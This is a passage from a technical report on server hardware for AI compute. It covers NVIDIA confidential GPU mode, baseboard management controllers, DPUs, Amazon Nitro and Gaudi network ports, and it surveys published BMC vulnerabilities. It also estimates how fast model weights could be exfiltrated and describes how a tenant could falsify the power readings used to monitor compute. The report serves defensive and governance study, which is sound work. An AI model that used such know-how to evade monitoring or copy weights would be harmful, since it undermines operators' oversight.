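The operator still chooses the mode. According to Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, the host or the BMC can change it, and the change takes effect after a GPU reset. The reset erases the GPU's memory and keys, so an operator can't turn the protection off during a job and then read the data. A tenant can check the mode through attestation, a signed statement by the GPU about its identity and firmware.

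This mode limits what an operator can learn from monitoring. According to *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), the GPU closes management paths that could expose a tenant's data and limits the rest to "card health". It also disables the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. The paper doesn't list the remaining health readings, so an operator would need to check that power readings are still available before using them to estimate a tenant's use of AI.

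In confidential mode, the operator can still shut the machine down. NVIDIA excludes denial of service from the protection's scope, and Nertney and Mandakolathur give cutting the GPU's power as an example. The mode therefore hides much from the operator but does little to prevent it from stopping a job.

The protection varies by GPU generation. In one multi-GPU mode, where a tenant uses all eight GPUs of a Hopper server, data travels between the GPUs unencrypted. Blackwell encrypts these connections.

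*Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin et al., 2024) measured how much confidential computing mode slows three language models on a single H100 or H200. With the mode on, the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, produced 6.85 percent fewer tokens (pieces of text) per second on the H100 and 8.84 percent fewer on the H200. For the two smaller models, users waited 18 to 26 percent longer for the first token.

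The H100 showed no measurable slowdown on the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. But that model produced only about 2.5 tokens per second, well below the 6 that Zhu and colleagues consider necessary for comfortable reading. When calculation is this slow, encrypting data takes up a small share of the total time, so a faster setup might slow down more. The tests also didn't cover training or jobs that use several GPUs.

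### What closed firmware conceals

In confidential mode, the tenant relies on NVIDIA's firmware rather than on the operator's good behaviour. Gu and colleagues did not have the firmware's source code. To assess how well this protection works, they modified the open-source parts of the driver to record its messages, ran altered copies of some software libraries, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

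In one test, the researchers read the GPU's control registers from the host. Registers are small storage locations that hold a device's settings and status. The researchers made about 4.2 million reads, covering the whole 16-megabyte address range. Roughly 333,000 locations (7.94 percent) returned a nonzero value in ordinary mode, compared with 1,042 in confidential mode.

This is good evidence that the GPU's firewall blocks most access. It doesn't show that the remaining 1,042 locations are harmless, since NVIDIA doesn't publish what they do. The researchers also couldn't distinguish a protected location that returns zero from one that has no function.

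They then examined six routes that data takes between the confidential virtual machine and the GPU. On the route for commands to the GSP, the GPU and driver encrypt the contents but leave some accompanying information readable. A hostile host could use this information to follow the GPU's activity and might be able to disrupt the order of commands. On another route, the duration of a transfer could reveal its size. The researchers recommended encrypting the accompanying information and making the timing less revealing, and reported all their findings to NVIDIA. None of the findings involved reading a tenant's data or a model's weights.

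CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, transfers the tenant's data, code and model weights. This route matters most for an AI company, but the researchers could draw the fewest conclusions about it because CUDA's main components are closed-source. They could offer only what they called "reasoned speculation" about how CUDA protects the data, code and weights.

It remains uncertain which processor inside the chip handles attestation. NVIDIA has attributed it to the FSP in a talk and to SEC2 in its patents, while according to the forum thread on the root of trust, the signing happens in a section of the GSP. Gu and colleagues consider the difference between the FSP and SEC2 unimportant for security, because a tenant has to trust both. The difference would matter more to someone who found a flaw in one of them and needed to know whether an intruder could use it to forge an attestation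 report.

The researchers found no hidden functions in the firmware, but this is weak evidence that none exist. They were looking for weaknesses in data protection, and a function that responds only to a secret command wouldn't show up in a record of normal traffic.

A fuller audit is difficult, partly because NVIDIA encrypts some of its firmware, so outsiders may not be able to read the instructions. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary* mentions no known plans to publish the source code of other parts of the driver. Signature checks also prevent owners from replacing the firmware with an inspected version.

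Attestation can confirm that a GPU is running a particular version of NVIDIA's firmware, but not what that version does. NVIDIA could narrow this gap by letting inspectors read the source code and build the firmware themselves. If their build had the same hash as NVIDIA's, they would know that the GPU was running the code they had read. They would still have to trust the boot ROM and the circuits.

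### AMD, Google and Amazon

AMD's GPUs also use firmware that the host supplies. Phoronix quotes 80 megabytes for the AMD folder in Linux's shared firmware collection, compared with 62 megabytes for NVIDIA's new GSP files. The AMD folder covers more than a decade of GPUs, so these figures don't show which company's firmware is larger on any one chip. They also don't show how AMD divides work among processors or whether any of them starts without the host.

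Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips are separate designs, so their startup sequences can't be inferred from NVIDIA's. Confidential mode on an NVIDIA GPU lets a tenant trust the chip maker without trusting the operator. When a tenant rents a TPU from Google or a Trainium chip from Amazon, the chip maker is also the operator, so even a technically identical mode would protect the tenant mainly from individual employees and intruders, and much less from the company itself.

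### The four questions for the processors inside the GPU

The table covers Hopper and Blackwell. It omits the PMU because the public evidence about its role on these GPUs is too thin.

| Question | FSP | GSP | SEC2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run when the host is off, or when an intruder controls the host software? | It needs power to the GPU but not host software. An intruder can't make it run altered firmware unless the signature check fails. | It needs power and firmware from the host. An intruder can withhold the firmware or choose another accepted version, but can't alter it. | It needs power to the GPU. How it starts is only partly public. |
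| Can someone reach it without the host software? | Probably. The BMC can change the confidential-mode setting, which is also available through the FSP. | There is no documented route. It communicates with the driver. | There is no documented route. Drivers and CUDA programs use it through the host. |
| Can it change or stop the accelerator's work without the host software's cooperation? | It can refuse to start the GSP's firmware, which stops most recent GPUs from working. | It manages the GPU, so its firmware could probably do so. NVIDIA documents no such command for outsiders. | In confidential mode, it can reject commands that fail its checks. |
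| Can the host software detect or block what it does? | The driver receives an error when a check fails, but can't override the result. | The driver sees the replies to its requests, but not the work inside the GSP. On Hopper and earlier, an administrator may be able to avoid using it. | The driver can see some of the results, but not the firmware's internal work. |

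## Network connections outside the host's control

The BMC and the processors inside a GPU can run without the host software, but someone at a distance can use them only if messages get in and out. For that, a component needs five things:

1. power
2. a processor that runs its own code
3. a physical link, such as a socket for a network cable
4. an address on the network
5. a route out of the building, through switches and routers that pass on its traffic

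The component can't communicate independently if one of these is missing or if only the host can supply it. The FSP in a GPU, for instance, has power and a processor but no network socket.

### The BMC's own port

On recent Supermicro servers, the BMC easily meets the first four conditions. The chip has two Arm cores, 4 gigabytes of memory and a 1 gigabit per second Ethernet connection. It runs on auxiliary power and can get an address automatically from the network.

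The operator chooses how to connect the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) to a network. In September 2025, Intel published a reference design for a cluster of 32 servers with its Gaudi 3 accelerators. It puts the BMCs on a separate management network with the switches' management ports and each rack's power distribution units. Three VLANs, which are separate virtual networks on the same physical network, keep these groups apart. The servers that manage the cluster also connect to this network, so the BMCs don't need an internet connection. Some owners still connect BMCs to the internet. Moore's scan found 83,659 that answered on the public internet.

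A dedicated port makes the BMC easy to isolate. The operator can write separate rules for its switch port, or unplug one cable.

### Two computers behind one cable

On many servers, the BMC can also share a network port with the host. The BMC then uses the host's network card through NC-SI (Network Controller Sideband Interface), which DMTF's *DSP0222 1.2.0* defines.

The BMC gives the card its own MAC address, the hardware address that identifies a network interface. The card checks the destination of each incoming packet, then sends the BMC's packets over the sideband link and the host's packets to the host. The BMC's outgoing packets travel over the sideband link to the card and leave through the same cable as the host's.

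DMTF intends NC-SI to work independently of the host's use of the card, and the standard does not make the link visible to the host. The host operating system's firewall therefore never handles the BMC's packets. On the network, the BMC appears as an ordinary Ethernet device.

The switch at the other end of the cable can tell the two computers apart by their MAC addresses, but only if someone configures it to. Moore points out that administrators write access rules for such a port with the server in mind, although the BMC uses it too. A rule that lets the server download software from the internet might give the BMC the same access.

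The cables don't always show which port the BMC uses. The board's designer decides which connections exist, but an administrator of the BMC can often switch between them with a command. On Huawei's servers, according to Moore, a less powerful "operator" account is enough. Supermicro lists "network failover" as a feature. On a server with failover, unplugging the dedicated cable might move the BMC to the host's port instead of disconnecting it. One BMC can also have sideband links to several network cards, so anyone isolating it has to check them all.

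NVIDIA's *NC-SI Interface* describes an older server platform on which the sideband link runs at 100 megabits per second, a thousandth the speed of the card's network ports. The BMC gets an address automatically only while those ports are up. A BMC that shares a port therefore depends on a card the host also uses. An operator who needs the BMC in an emergency should test whether a host administrator can take the port down.

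### The precedent in office computers

Intel began putting a similar small computer, the Management Engine, into ordinary PCs in the 2000s. It can run while the PC is off but plugged in. On many business models it supports Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets a company's technicians turn on a PC, see its screen and repair it when the operating system won't start. AMT shares the PC's network connection with the operating system, much as a BMC does on a shared port.

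The Management Engine meets the first three conditions on any PC with a suitable network connection, but an administrator has to set up AMT before anyone can use it remotely. The one documented abuse by an espionage group, which Microsoft reported in 2017, relied on AMT, a feature that Intel advertised, rather than on the hidden function that critics have long suspected the Management Engine of containing.

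Owners who don't need AMT can leave it off. They can't normally remove the Management Engine itself, because the PC needs it to start.

### Network cards that enforce rules on the host

A host with a DPU depends on the card for network access. NVIDIA's *Modes of Operation* describes three modes for BlueField cards, which differ in who controls the traffic and who can change the mode.

| Mode | What controls the host's traffic | Can a host administrator change the mode? |
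|---|---|---|
| NIC mode | The host. On a BlueField-3, the card's Arm processors are inactive. | Yes, by default |
| DPU mode | Software on the card's Arm processors | Yes, unless the operator locks this setting |
| DPU mode with Zero Trust | Software on the card's Arm processors | No |

In DPU mode, the card blocks the host's network access at startup until the card's own software has loaded a set of rules. Packets then pass through a virtual switch, a program that runs on the card's processors. The program can examine the first packet of a connection and give the card's hardware a rule for handling the rest at full speed. If the operator forbids a destination, the host can't send packets there through this card, even if the tenant has full rights over the host's operating system.

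NVIDIA classes ordinary DPU mode as "host-trusted". By default, a host administrator can put the card into NIC mode and reset it, which removes the operator's rules. Zero Trust mode prevents this. The operator then manages the card only through its Arm processors or its management controller, and can also stop the host from installing firmware on it. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and SNAP Block Bootable* (January 2026) explains how to use this mode on servers that tenants rent whole. In that design, the card provides the host with a boot disk as well as a network.

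The presence of a DPU therefore doesn't show that anyone has restricted the host. For example, the BlueField-3s in NVIDIA's cluster design for the DGX B200 run in NIC mode, so they enforce nothing. Even if they did enforce rules, those rules wouldn't cover the server's eight other network cards. An inspector would need to know the mode of every card and where each cable leads.

An intruder could also take over a DPU, and anyone who controls it can read or change the host's unencrypted traffic. BlueField also has its own management controller, which connects to the management network. According to NVIDIA's *Miscellaneous*, the server's root of trust can cut both the card and its controller off from that network. The connection is on by default, but once the server disables it, it stays off through restarts.

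Any running host connected to a BlueField can delay an ordinary hard reset of the card. According to NVIDIA's *Reset Control*, the reset proceeds only when every connected host is asserting PERST, a signal that holds devices in reset. This rule is probably meant to prevent a running server from losing its network card by accident. It offers little protection against a determined administrator, because NVIDIA also documents a forced reset that doesn't wait for the hosts.

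### Amazon's Nitro cards

Amazon Web Services (AWS) builds a similar separation into its cloud through the Nitro System, which it describes as the platform for all its modern rented servers (AWS, 2024). According to AWS's *The components of the Nitro System*, each server contains one or more Nitro Cards, which are separate computers that share the server's case and power supply. All access to the outside network goes through these cards, even when a customer rents the whole machine and there is no hypervisor.

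A security chip on the server board holds the main processor and the BMC in reset until the main card, the Nitro Controller, has verified their firmware. The chip also prevents a customer with full control of the main processor from changing the server's firmware.

Some Nitro servers contain AWS's own accelerators, as well as other companies' GPUs. A customer who controls such a server's operating system still has to go through AWS's cards to reach anything outside the server.

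According to AWS's *Passive communications design*, the Nitro Controller never starts a connection on Amazon's control network in normal operation. Instead, Amazon's management servers connect to it, send commands and collect measurements and logs. If the controller tries to start a connection, AWS treats this as evidence of a firmware fault or an intrusion and alerts its staff.

Other operators could apply the same rule to ordinary BMCs, because a Redfish client can collect readings at regular intervals. They would have to turn off features that start connections from the BMC, such as email alerts, or direct that traffic to a server on the management network. The rule wouldn't stop an intruder from hiding data in replies, but the intruder would also need control of a machine that receives them.

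All of this is Amazon's account of its own system. In a presentation, AWS (2026) also claims that no person or system can log in to these hosts or read customers' memory. Customers can't open the servers to check, so they have to rely on Amazon's word, its contracts and any outside audits.

### Accelerators with built-in Ethernet

Gaudi 3 has its own physical link to the network, which most accelerators lack. Each chip has 24 Ethernet ports that run at 200 gigabits per second. In an eight-accelerator server, 21 of them connect the chip to its neighbours and three lead out of the server. A plug-in card version has two external connectors that run at 400 gigabits per second, according to a technical paper from Intel.

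The host still supplies most of what these ports need. In Intel's reference design, a file on the host's disk holds the network addresses for all 24 outside links of a server. Intel's *Driver and Software Installation* tells administrators to bring the ports up from the host every time the driver loads. The chip's firmware might be able to send packets without this setup, since it is closer to the hardware than the driver, but Intel documents no such function.

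In the reference design, the outside ports also have no route out of the building unless the operator connects their network to another one. That network only connects accelerators with one another, and the ports have private addresses. Routers on the public internet don't forward packets sent to such addresses.

Gaudi 3's external network ports are on by default. Intel's *Disable/Enable External NICs* describes how to turn them off, either through the BMC before the server boots or with a host command while the driver isn't loaded. The setting lasts only until the next power cycle. A similar host command turns all the ports back on, and Intel doesn't specify whether it overrides the BMC's setting. An operator who distrusts the tenant would do better to block the ports at the switch.

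The older Gaudi 2 seems to give the operator firmer control. It stores the setting in non-volatile memory, and changing it requires lifting write protection through the BMC. A tenant without BMC access therefore shouldn't be able to change the setting from the host.

Intel's *Scale-out via Host NIC* explains that Gaudi accelerators can communicate with other servers through the host's network cards as well as through their built-in ports. Turning off the built-in ports therefore doesn't isolate the server.

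### What an NVIDIA GPU can send by itself

Ordinary NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, such as the H100 and B200, have no documented external network interface of their own. They have a PCIe connection to the server, NVLink connections to other GPUs, and the management bus. Juniper's *Identifying NICs and GPUs mappings and assigning the appropriate interface name* describes how GPUs reach other machines through separate network cards, and notes that any GPU can use any card. Habana, the company behind Gaudi, promoted its product over GPUs by pointing out that GPUs need these separate cards. Some products put a GPU and a network chip on the same card or board, but the network chip is still a separate device.

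A GPU could therefore answer a request about its location only if the host or the management controllers relayed the messages.

NVLink lets GPUs read and write one another's memory, within a server or across a rack-sized system such as the GB200. It is much faster than an ordinary network, but it doesn't connect to one. A program on a GPU can use NVLink to pass data to another GPU, but sending that data onto an ordinary network still requires a network card.

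The host always sets up the connection for transfers between servers, but depending on the method, it may have little to do afterwards.

| Method | What the host does at setup | What the host does in each transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy through main memory | Loads the drivers and opens a connection | Copies the data out of the GPU and orders the network card to send it |
| Direct transfer | Also gives the network card access to GPU memory | Orders the card to send the data, which bypasses main memory |
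| Transfer that the GPU starts | Also gives the GPU access to the card's list of send requests | Nothing, in the most direct version |

The last method is useful when GPUs exchange many small messages, because the GPU doesn't have to wait for the main processor each time. The program on the GPU can send data only over connections that the host has opened, so it can't use this method to contact an arbitrary address on the internet. The host also loads the program, and the transfers end if the host stops it.

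A monitoring program that counts packets in the operating system misses data that goes straight from the GPU to the network card, which could be nearly all of a training job's traffic. That data still passes through a switch outside the server, so an operator can measure it there without relying on the host.

Direct transfers can also weaken the isolation between devices. For one type of direct transfer between Gaudi and a network card, Intel tells administrators to disable PCIe Access Control Services. This feature can force traffic between devices through the IOMMU, which checks the addresses. When the feature is disabled, the operator depends more on the devices' firmware working correctly.

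### How fast a terabyte could leave

The management network is slow compared with the links between GPUs, but it is fast enough to matter to someone protecting a model. A model with 500 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 1 terabyte. Over a management port of 1 gigabit per second, sending it would take

8,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 1,000,000,000 bits per second = 8,000 seconds,

or about 2.2 hours. Over the 100-megabit sideband link in NVIDIA's example, it would take about 22 hours.

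These times assume that an intruder can use the port's full speed and feed the weights to the BMC just as quickly. The real transfer would probably be slower, because NVIDIA's documented BMC commands don't read GPU memory and a BMC with 4 gigabytes of memory would have to pass the model on in pieces. A defender still shouldn't rely on a slower transfer, because an intruder who controls both the host and the BMC could send the weights over the internal link between them.

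The management network therefore needs its own limit on outgoing traffic. At 1 megabit per second, sending the same terabyte would take about 93 days. That rate leaves room for ordinary monitoring. If all 324 sensors on Cisco's eight-GPU server each sent 100 bytes every second, they would use about 0.26 megabits per second. Firmware updates and disc images travel towards the BMC, so the limit would hardly affect them. Remote screen sessions would need a temporary exception.

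A limit on each port isn't enough, because an intruder could divide the model among several BMCs. A cluster of 32 servers, each sending 1 megabit per second, would transmit the terabyte in just under three days. The operator also needs a limit where the management network connects to other networks, or no connection there at all. On shared ports, the switch has to apply the limit to the BMC's MAC address, since a limit on the whole port would slow the host as well.

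### The four questions for network connections

| Question | BMC's network port | BlueField in Zero Trust mode, or Nitro | Gaudi 3's Ethernet ports | NVIDIA GPU's links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it run when the host is off, or when an intruder controls the host software? | Yes. A shared port also needs a working network card. | It keeps its rules when an intruder controls the host. Nitro also runs before the host starts. For BlueField, this depends on how the server powers the card. | In documented use, the ports need the host's driver. An intruder in the host can use them. | They need the host for setup. An intruder in the host can use them. |
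| Can someone reach it without the host software? | Yes, over the management network or the shared cable. | Yes, through the card's own management connection. | Only to turn ports on or off, through the BMC before the server boots. | Not over a network. The BMC can reach the GPU over the management bus. |
| Can it change or stop the accelerator's work without the host software's cooperation? | It carries commands to the BMC, which can limit power or turn the host off. | It can block traffic that passes through the card, which stops jobs that depend on it. | Turning off the outside ports disrupts jobs that use them to reach other servers. Work within the server can continue. | A program on one GPU can change another's memory, but only after the host has set up access. |
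| Can the host software detect or block what it does? | It has no standard way to see the BMC's traffic, even on a shared port. | It can notice blocked connections but can't change the rules. | It can read the ports' status and has its own command to turn them on. | It may miss individual transfers, but it can stop the program that makes them. |

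## Security failures in management controllers

The baseboard management controller (BMC) can supervise a server only while the operator controls the BMC. Intruders have taken over BMCs in real attacks, and a 2026 survey found tens of thousands of BMCs that an intruder could take over without a password.

### An implant that survived reinstallation

In 2021, the security company Amnpardaz reported iLOBleed, a malicious program inside iLO, the BMC in HPE servers. According to Moore, the program had been there since about 2020 and could wipe the host's disks on command. Spider's Web's *Twoje dane na wyciągnięcie kursora. Bo przyoszczędzili na serwerach* (2026) reports that the program came back after administrators reinstalled the operating system, because it was stored on the BMC's own flash chip.

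iLOBleed simulated the firmware update that should have removed it, and stayed in place. Administrators normally learn a BMC's firmware version from the BMC itself, so they had no easy way to notice that the update hadn't happened. For the same reason, checking the firmware version that a compromised BMC reports wouldn't reveal that its power readings were false. There is no sign that iLOBleed falsified readings, and its known purpose was to destroy data.

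The intruders used a flaw that HPE had fixed four years earlier. The owners of the infected servers hadn't installed the update.

### One flaw in many brands of server

Many server makers buy their BMC firmware instead of writing it. More than a dozen use MegaRAC, a product of American Megatrends International (AMI), so a flaw in MegaRAC can affect many brands.

Eclypsium, a firmware security company, found a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) that let an intruder take full control of a baseboard management controller (BMC) over the network without a password. Its severity score is 10 out of 10. BeyondMachines' *Critical authentication bypass vulnerability in AMI MegaRAC BMC software* lists possible effects including ransomware, altered firmware, endless restarts that the owner can't stop, and physical damage from excessive voltage. One of the affected models was the HPE Cray XD670, a server for eight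 NVIDIA GPUs.

AMI released a fix on 11 March 2025. Each server maker then had to build the fix into its own firmware, and each operator had to take servers out of service to install it. HPE had an update ready by 20 March and Lenovo released one on 17 April. Dell's servers weren't affected because Dell uses its own BMC software. At the time, Eclypsium had found over 1,000 potentially exposed servers on the internet but knew of no attacks.

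On 25 June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. According to Moore, it was the first BMC flaw on the list. AMI's fix was 106 days old by then, but some server makers still hadn't released their own versions, according to *Actively exploited vulnerability gives extraordinary control over server fleets*. The article lists NVIDIA, AMD and Supermicro among the companies that use this type of AMI firmware, but doesn't specify which of their products had the flaw.

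There are no public details about who carried out the attacks or which servers they hit. Eclypsium suspected espionage groups working for the Chinese government. The groups it named have attacked firmware before, but that is weak evidence that they carried out these attacks.

### How many controllers are easy to take over

Moore, a co-founder of the security company runZero, presented his measurements at two conferences in August 2026. He used a scanner to check 170,869 internet addresses that seemed to belong to management devices, and devices at 126,151 of them responded. He then ran the same checks on 130,448 devices inside the corporate networks of runZero's customers, according to Network World's *Out of band, out of mind*.

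The scanner classified 27,796 of the internet devices, or 22 percent, as probable decoys, which security researchers put online to attract and study intruders. Moore counted the decoys but didn't test them for flaws.

His main result is the share of devices that an intruder could take over easily, without a valid account:

| | Internet | Corporate networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices in the sample | 125,430 | 130,448 |
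| Easy to take over through previously known flaws | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| Easy to take over once Moore's new findings are included | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

The devices were as insecure in the second row as in the third, because the flaws were already there. Anyone else who had found them could have used them. The share of devices thought to be safe therefore depends partly on how hard people have looked for flaws.

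Excluding decoys, about 29 percent of the internet devices would be easy to take over, almost the same share as in the corporate sample. The internet devices appear safer in the full count mostly because it includes the decoys.

The internet sample has 126,151 devices on some of Moore's slides and 125,430 on others. In Moore's second talk, the share rises from 8 to 21 percent on the internet and from 12 to 30 percent on corporate networks. Moore counts default and weak passwords in that talk, which probably explains the higher starting figures. Both versions show a large increase and end at similar levels, so the conclusion doesn't depend on which is correct.

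Sources differ more on how many BMCs have a weakness in IPMI (Intelligent Platform Management Interface), an older standard for sending commands to BMCs. Version 2.0 requires the BMC to disclose a value derived from an account's password before the user has logged in, which makes weak passwords easier to recover. Makers can't fix this without departing from the standard, but owners can often turn IPMI off. TechSpot reports that 75,000 BMCs on the internet have this weakness, while Moore's slides give 24,129. The security company Lava found 24,650 in its own scan, according to The Hacker News' *24,650 Internet-Exposed BMCs Disclose IPMI Password Hashes Before Login*. Lava's result strongly supports the lower figure.

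Moore also found 694 HPE controllers in 84 organisations that still had their factory password. Of these, 269 were running the last firmware HPE released for their generation, so their owners had updated the software but not changed the password. The true number of controllers with factory passwords is probably higher, because he could count only those whose passwords he recovered.

Neither sample is representative of AI data centres. Network World reports that some of the exposed devices controlled a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware, and Lava's scan also found AI systems, but neither source gives a percentage. A large AI company may isolate its BMCs much better than the average runZero customer. The flaws still matter to such a company if its servers use the same firmware.

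### What the findings cover and who has fixed them

Moore confirmed 123 findings in products from 31 vendors, rating 9 as critical and 14 as high-risk. Most of them require a valid account on the device, but he also found four ways to become an administrator without one, affecting three vendors' firmware. He tested nine physical servers from two vendors, and otherwise worked mainly by analysing firmware and running it in emulation.

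He used language models for much of this work. They processed 38 billion tokens in about a month, half of them for measuring how common the flaws were and only 6 percent for developing exploits. When he gave eight models the same HPE firmware, all eight found some of the flaws, but each of the two hardest was found by only one model. Most leads were wrong, so checking them took considerable effort. Intruders can use language models in the same way, which makes it riskier to leave old firmware in place on the assumption that nobody will examine it.

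The OpenBMC findings may be the most important for AI servers. NVIDIA, Dell and Supermicro use OpenBMC in some products, as do the largest cloud companies. According to TechSpot, one group of login flaws affects NVIDIA systems derived from OpenBMC. Moore's results also cover NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network card.

Network World described the vulnerabilities as "largely unpatched" in August. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* lists eight affected product lines, including HPE iLO, Dell iDRAC and AMI MegaRAC, and recommends that owners restrict access until updates are available. On 15 September, runZero disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC that let intruders bypass the login or gain extra privileges. As with AMI's firmware, every company that builds on OpenBMC must add the fixes to its own product.

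HPE has fixed a flaw in its iLO 6 controller that could make the controller unavailable. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63457* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, dates the flaw to 5 August but doesn't connect it to Moore's work. Operators therefore can't assume the latest firmware fixes everything Moore found, so they have to check each maker's advisories.

In 2023, NVIDIA researchers Tereshkin and Zabrocki presented 18 BMC bugs in a talk called *Breaking BMC*. Supermicro (2024) later credited Tereshkin with finding a critical flaw in the web server of its BMCs. Moore lists the flaw as exploitable before login. NVIDIA has good reason to look for such flaws because other companies often supply the BMCs that manage its GPUs.

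The HMC receives its commands through the BMC, so an intruder with administrator rights on the BMC can use the HMC's documented functions without finding a flaw in the HMC. Changing the GPU's firmware is harder because the GPU checks the firmware's signature.

### From the host to the controller, and back

Server makers provide channels from the host to the BMC so that administrators can configure the BMC from the operating system. On many servers, administrator rights on the host are enough to use these channels. On HPE's iLO 4, anyone with those rights can manage the BMC without a BMC password, and HPE offers this as a feature. OpenBMC allows something similar unless the operator turns on a filter.

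Some BMC chips from ASPEED also have hardware links that give the host access to all of the BMC's memory. Researchers made this public in January 2019, but makers continued to ship affected products for years. Firmware can turn the links off, although Moore warns that an intruder may be able to turn them back on.

An intruder who controls the BMC can use its ordinary functions to turn off or restart the host, though the tenant would notice. On some Dell servers, the BMC also supplies code that the main processor runs before the operating system loads, so the host has to trust the BMC at every startup.

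Taking over a host without restarting it is much harder. The intruder would usually need to change the host's main memory through the BMC, and the connection between the BMC and the host may not allow it. On HPE's iLO 4, the BMC can access host memory through a 16-megabyte window. On a newer ASPEED chip, Moore found a way to write to host memory but not to read it. A correctly configured IOMMU can also block the BMC's access.

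An intruder who controls the BMC could stop a training job fairly easily. Quietly changing the job or copying the model would take much more skill, and success would depend on the type of server and its settings.

An attacker could also reach the BMC through another component on the management bus. According to Moore, the bus doesn't authenticate the devices connected to it, and some BMC firmware mishandles incorrect data from them. An attacker might therefore be able to take over the BMC through a counterfeit part or a network card with compromised firmware. The attacker would first have to install or compromise such a part, so an attack is less likely to start this way than through the network or the host.

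### Tenants who rent the whole server

An ordinary intruder has to break into the host's operating system before using the channels from the host to the BMC, but a tenant who rents a whole physical server already has administrator rights on the host. A tenant who rents only a virtual machine normally can't reach these channels, because the operator's hypervisor controls access to the hardware.

The tenant may also have a motive to take over the BMC if the operator uses it to measure the tenant's power consumption or limit its GPUs, because the tenant could then falsify the readings or remove the limit. The operator could compare the readings with those from the rack's power distribution unit, a separate device. But this device needs protection too, because runZero's list of affected products includes power equipment from Raritan.

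The tenant could also put the next customer at risk by leaving altered BMC firmware on the server. Companies that rent out GPU servers may connect many customers' BMCs to the same management network. Express Computer's *A 20-year-old flaw just exposed thousands of data centers* warns that a compromised BMC could in theory give an attacker a route from one customer's server to another's, and advises customers to ask how their provider separates customers.

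Moore reports that companies that rent out physical servers turn off the channel that gives the host control of the BMC. Amazon's Nitro System goes further and blocks customers from changing the server's firmware.

The operator's own software can still give tenants access by mistake. In July 2026, OpenStack's *OSSA-2026-025* disclosed a flaw in Ironic, which sets up physical servers in clouds built on the open-source OpenStack software. The flaw let someone with permission to deploy a server send commands to that server's BMC. Operators had to update Ironic, for instance to version 37.0.1 in the newest affected series, because updating the BMC wouldn't have fixed the flaw.

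### Separate networks, accounts and closed channels

Moore gives operators six recommendations, in order of priority:

1. Turn off IPMI wherever possible.
2. Close the channels from the host to the BMC.
3. Give every device its own user name and password.
4. Manage BMCs only through Redfish.
5. Put each BMC on its own virtual network.
6. Use a dedicated management port instead of sharing one with the host.

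NVIDIA also recommends turning off IPMI on its GB200 if the operator doesn't need it. Moore thinks that disabling IPMI and switching to Redfish avoids most of the weaknesses he found, but the AMI flaw on CISA's list was in Redfish, and he also found flaws in web interfaces, including one that attackers can exploit without logging in. In his internet scan, 84,765 devices responded to Redfish, about twice as many as responded to IPMI.

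A separate management network keeps out most people who might exploit such flaws, which is especially useful before a fix is available. In April 2026, Cisco released an update for a flaw that let intruders change passwords on its BMCs and gain full control. Help Net Security's *Cisco IMC auth bypass vulnerability allows attackers to alter user passwords (CVE-2026-20093)* (2026) reports that the update was the only complete fix, and quotes the Dutch national cybersecurity centre's advice to keep management interfaces in a separate environment.

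Supermicro's *BMC/IPMI Security Vulnerability* cautions that an isolated network reduces the risk but does not eliminate it. An intruder who already controls the host can reach the BMC from inside the server. If all the BMCs share one isolated network, an intruder who takes over one can also try to attack the rest. Moore's advice to give each BMC its own virtual network addresses this second problem.

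A low-level BMC account given to an outside inspector for reading sensors may also be able to change the main processor's power and temperature limits. Moore found commands that change these limits assigned to the same access level in firmware from six vendors. He notes that the firmware may not actually allow what its settings indicate, so the operator would have to test the account before handing it over. A safer option is for the operator to run a program that collects the readings and sends them to the inspector, who then never needs to log in to the BMC.

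### Checks on the controller's own firmware

An external root-of-trust chip checks the BMC's firmware. NVIDIA's GB200 has one for the BMC and another for the HMC. Such a chip could stop an implant like iLOBleed from starting if its check works and the maker's signing key is safe.

An administrator of a GB200 can look up the signature type of the BMC and HMC firmware. However, the request goes to the BMC and the answer comes back through it, so a compromised BMC might be able to return a false answer. To trust the answer, the administrator would need a reply signed by the root-of-trust chip with a key that the BMC can't use.

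Firmware checks can also contain mistakes, as happened with Supermicro's BMCs. In *Have you patched?*, Ivanov (2026) recounts how the security company Binarly bypassed Supermicro's fix for a firmware-check flaw that had become public in January 2025. Binarly also found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, and two new entries appeared in the public list of vulnerabilities that September.

Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025) reports that the bypass could give an attacker complete control of the BMC, access to the host's operating system and a lasting foothold. Binarly's Matrosov says in Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* that the affected servers include some in AI data centres.

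According to Supermicro, an intruder needs high privileges to exploit these flaws, so they are less dangerous on their own than the AMI flaw. They become more serious when combined with another flaw that gives an intruder administrator rights. Supermicro has published a list of the affected boards and the firmware versions that fix the flaws.

Even a correct firmware check may not cover everything the BMC stores. Moore found that an intruder could make lasting changes to several generations of one vendor's BMCs through the saved configuration, without altering the firmware. These changes survived a BMC reset, and a check of the firmware alone would miss them.

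A BMC administrator can turn off the GB200's hardware write protection remotely. A physical switch on the server would offer more protection, although updating thousands of servers would then take much longer. A factory reset also restores the GB200's published default password, which stays in place until someone logs in and changes it.

### Official guidance

The US government first warned about the design of IPMI in July 2013. A census that year by Bonkoski, Bielawski and Halderman found about 100,000 BMCs on the internet, roughly 40 percent of them vulnerable. In June 2023, CISA and the US National Security Agency published advice on securing BMCs, and a federal directive gave US agencies 14 days to remove exposed management interfaces from the internet.

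Moore's 2026 scan still found 83,659 BMCs there. The two surveys used different methods, so the difference between their totals isn't a reliable measure of progress. The directive applies only to federal agencies, and private operators can ignore the advice. A customer who wants a private data centre to follow it would have to put the requirements in the contract and have someone check the BMCs.

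## Monitoring AI compute from below the operating system

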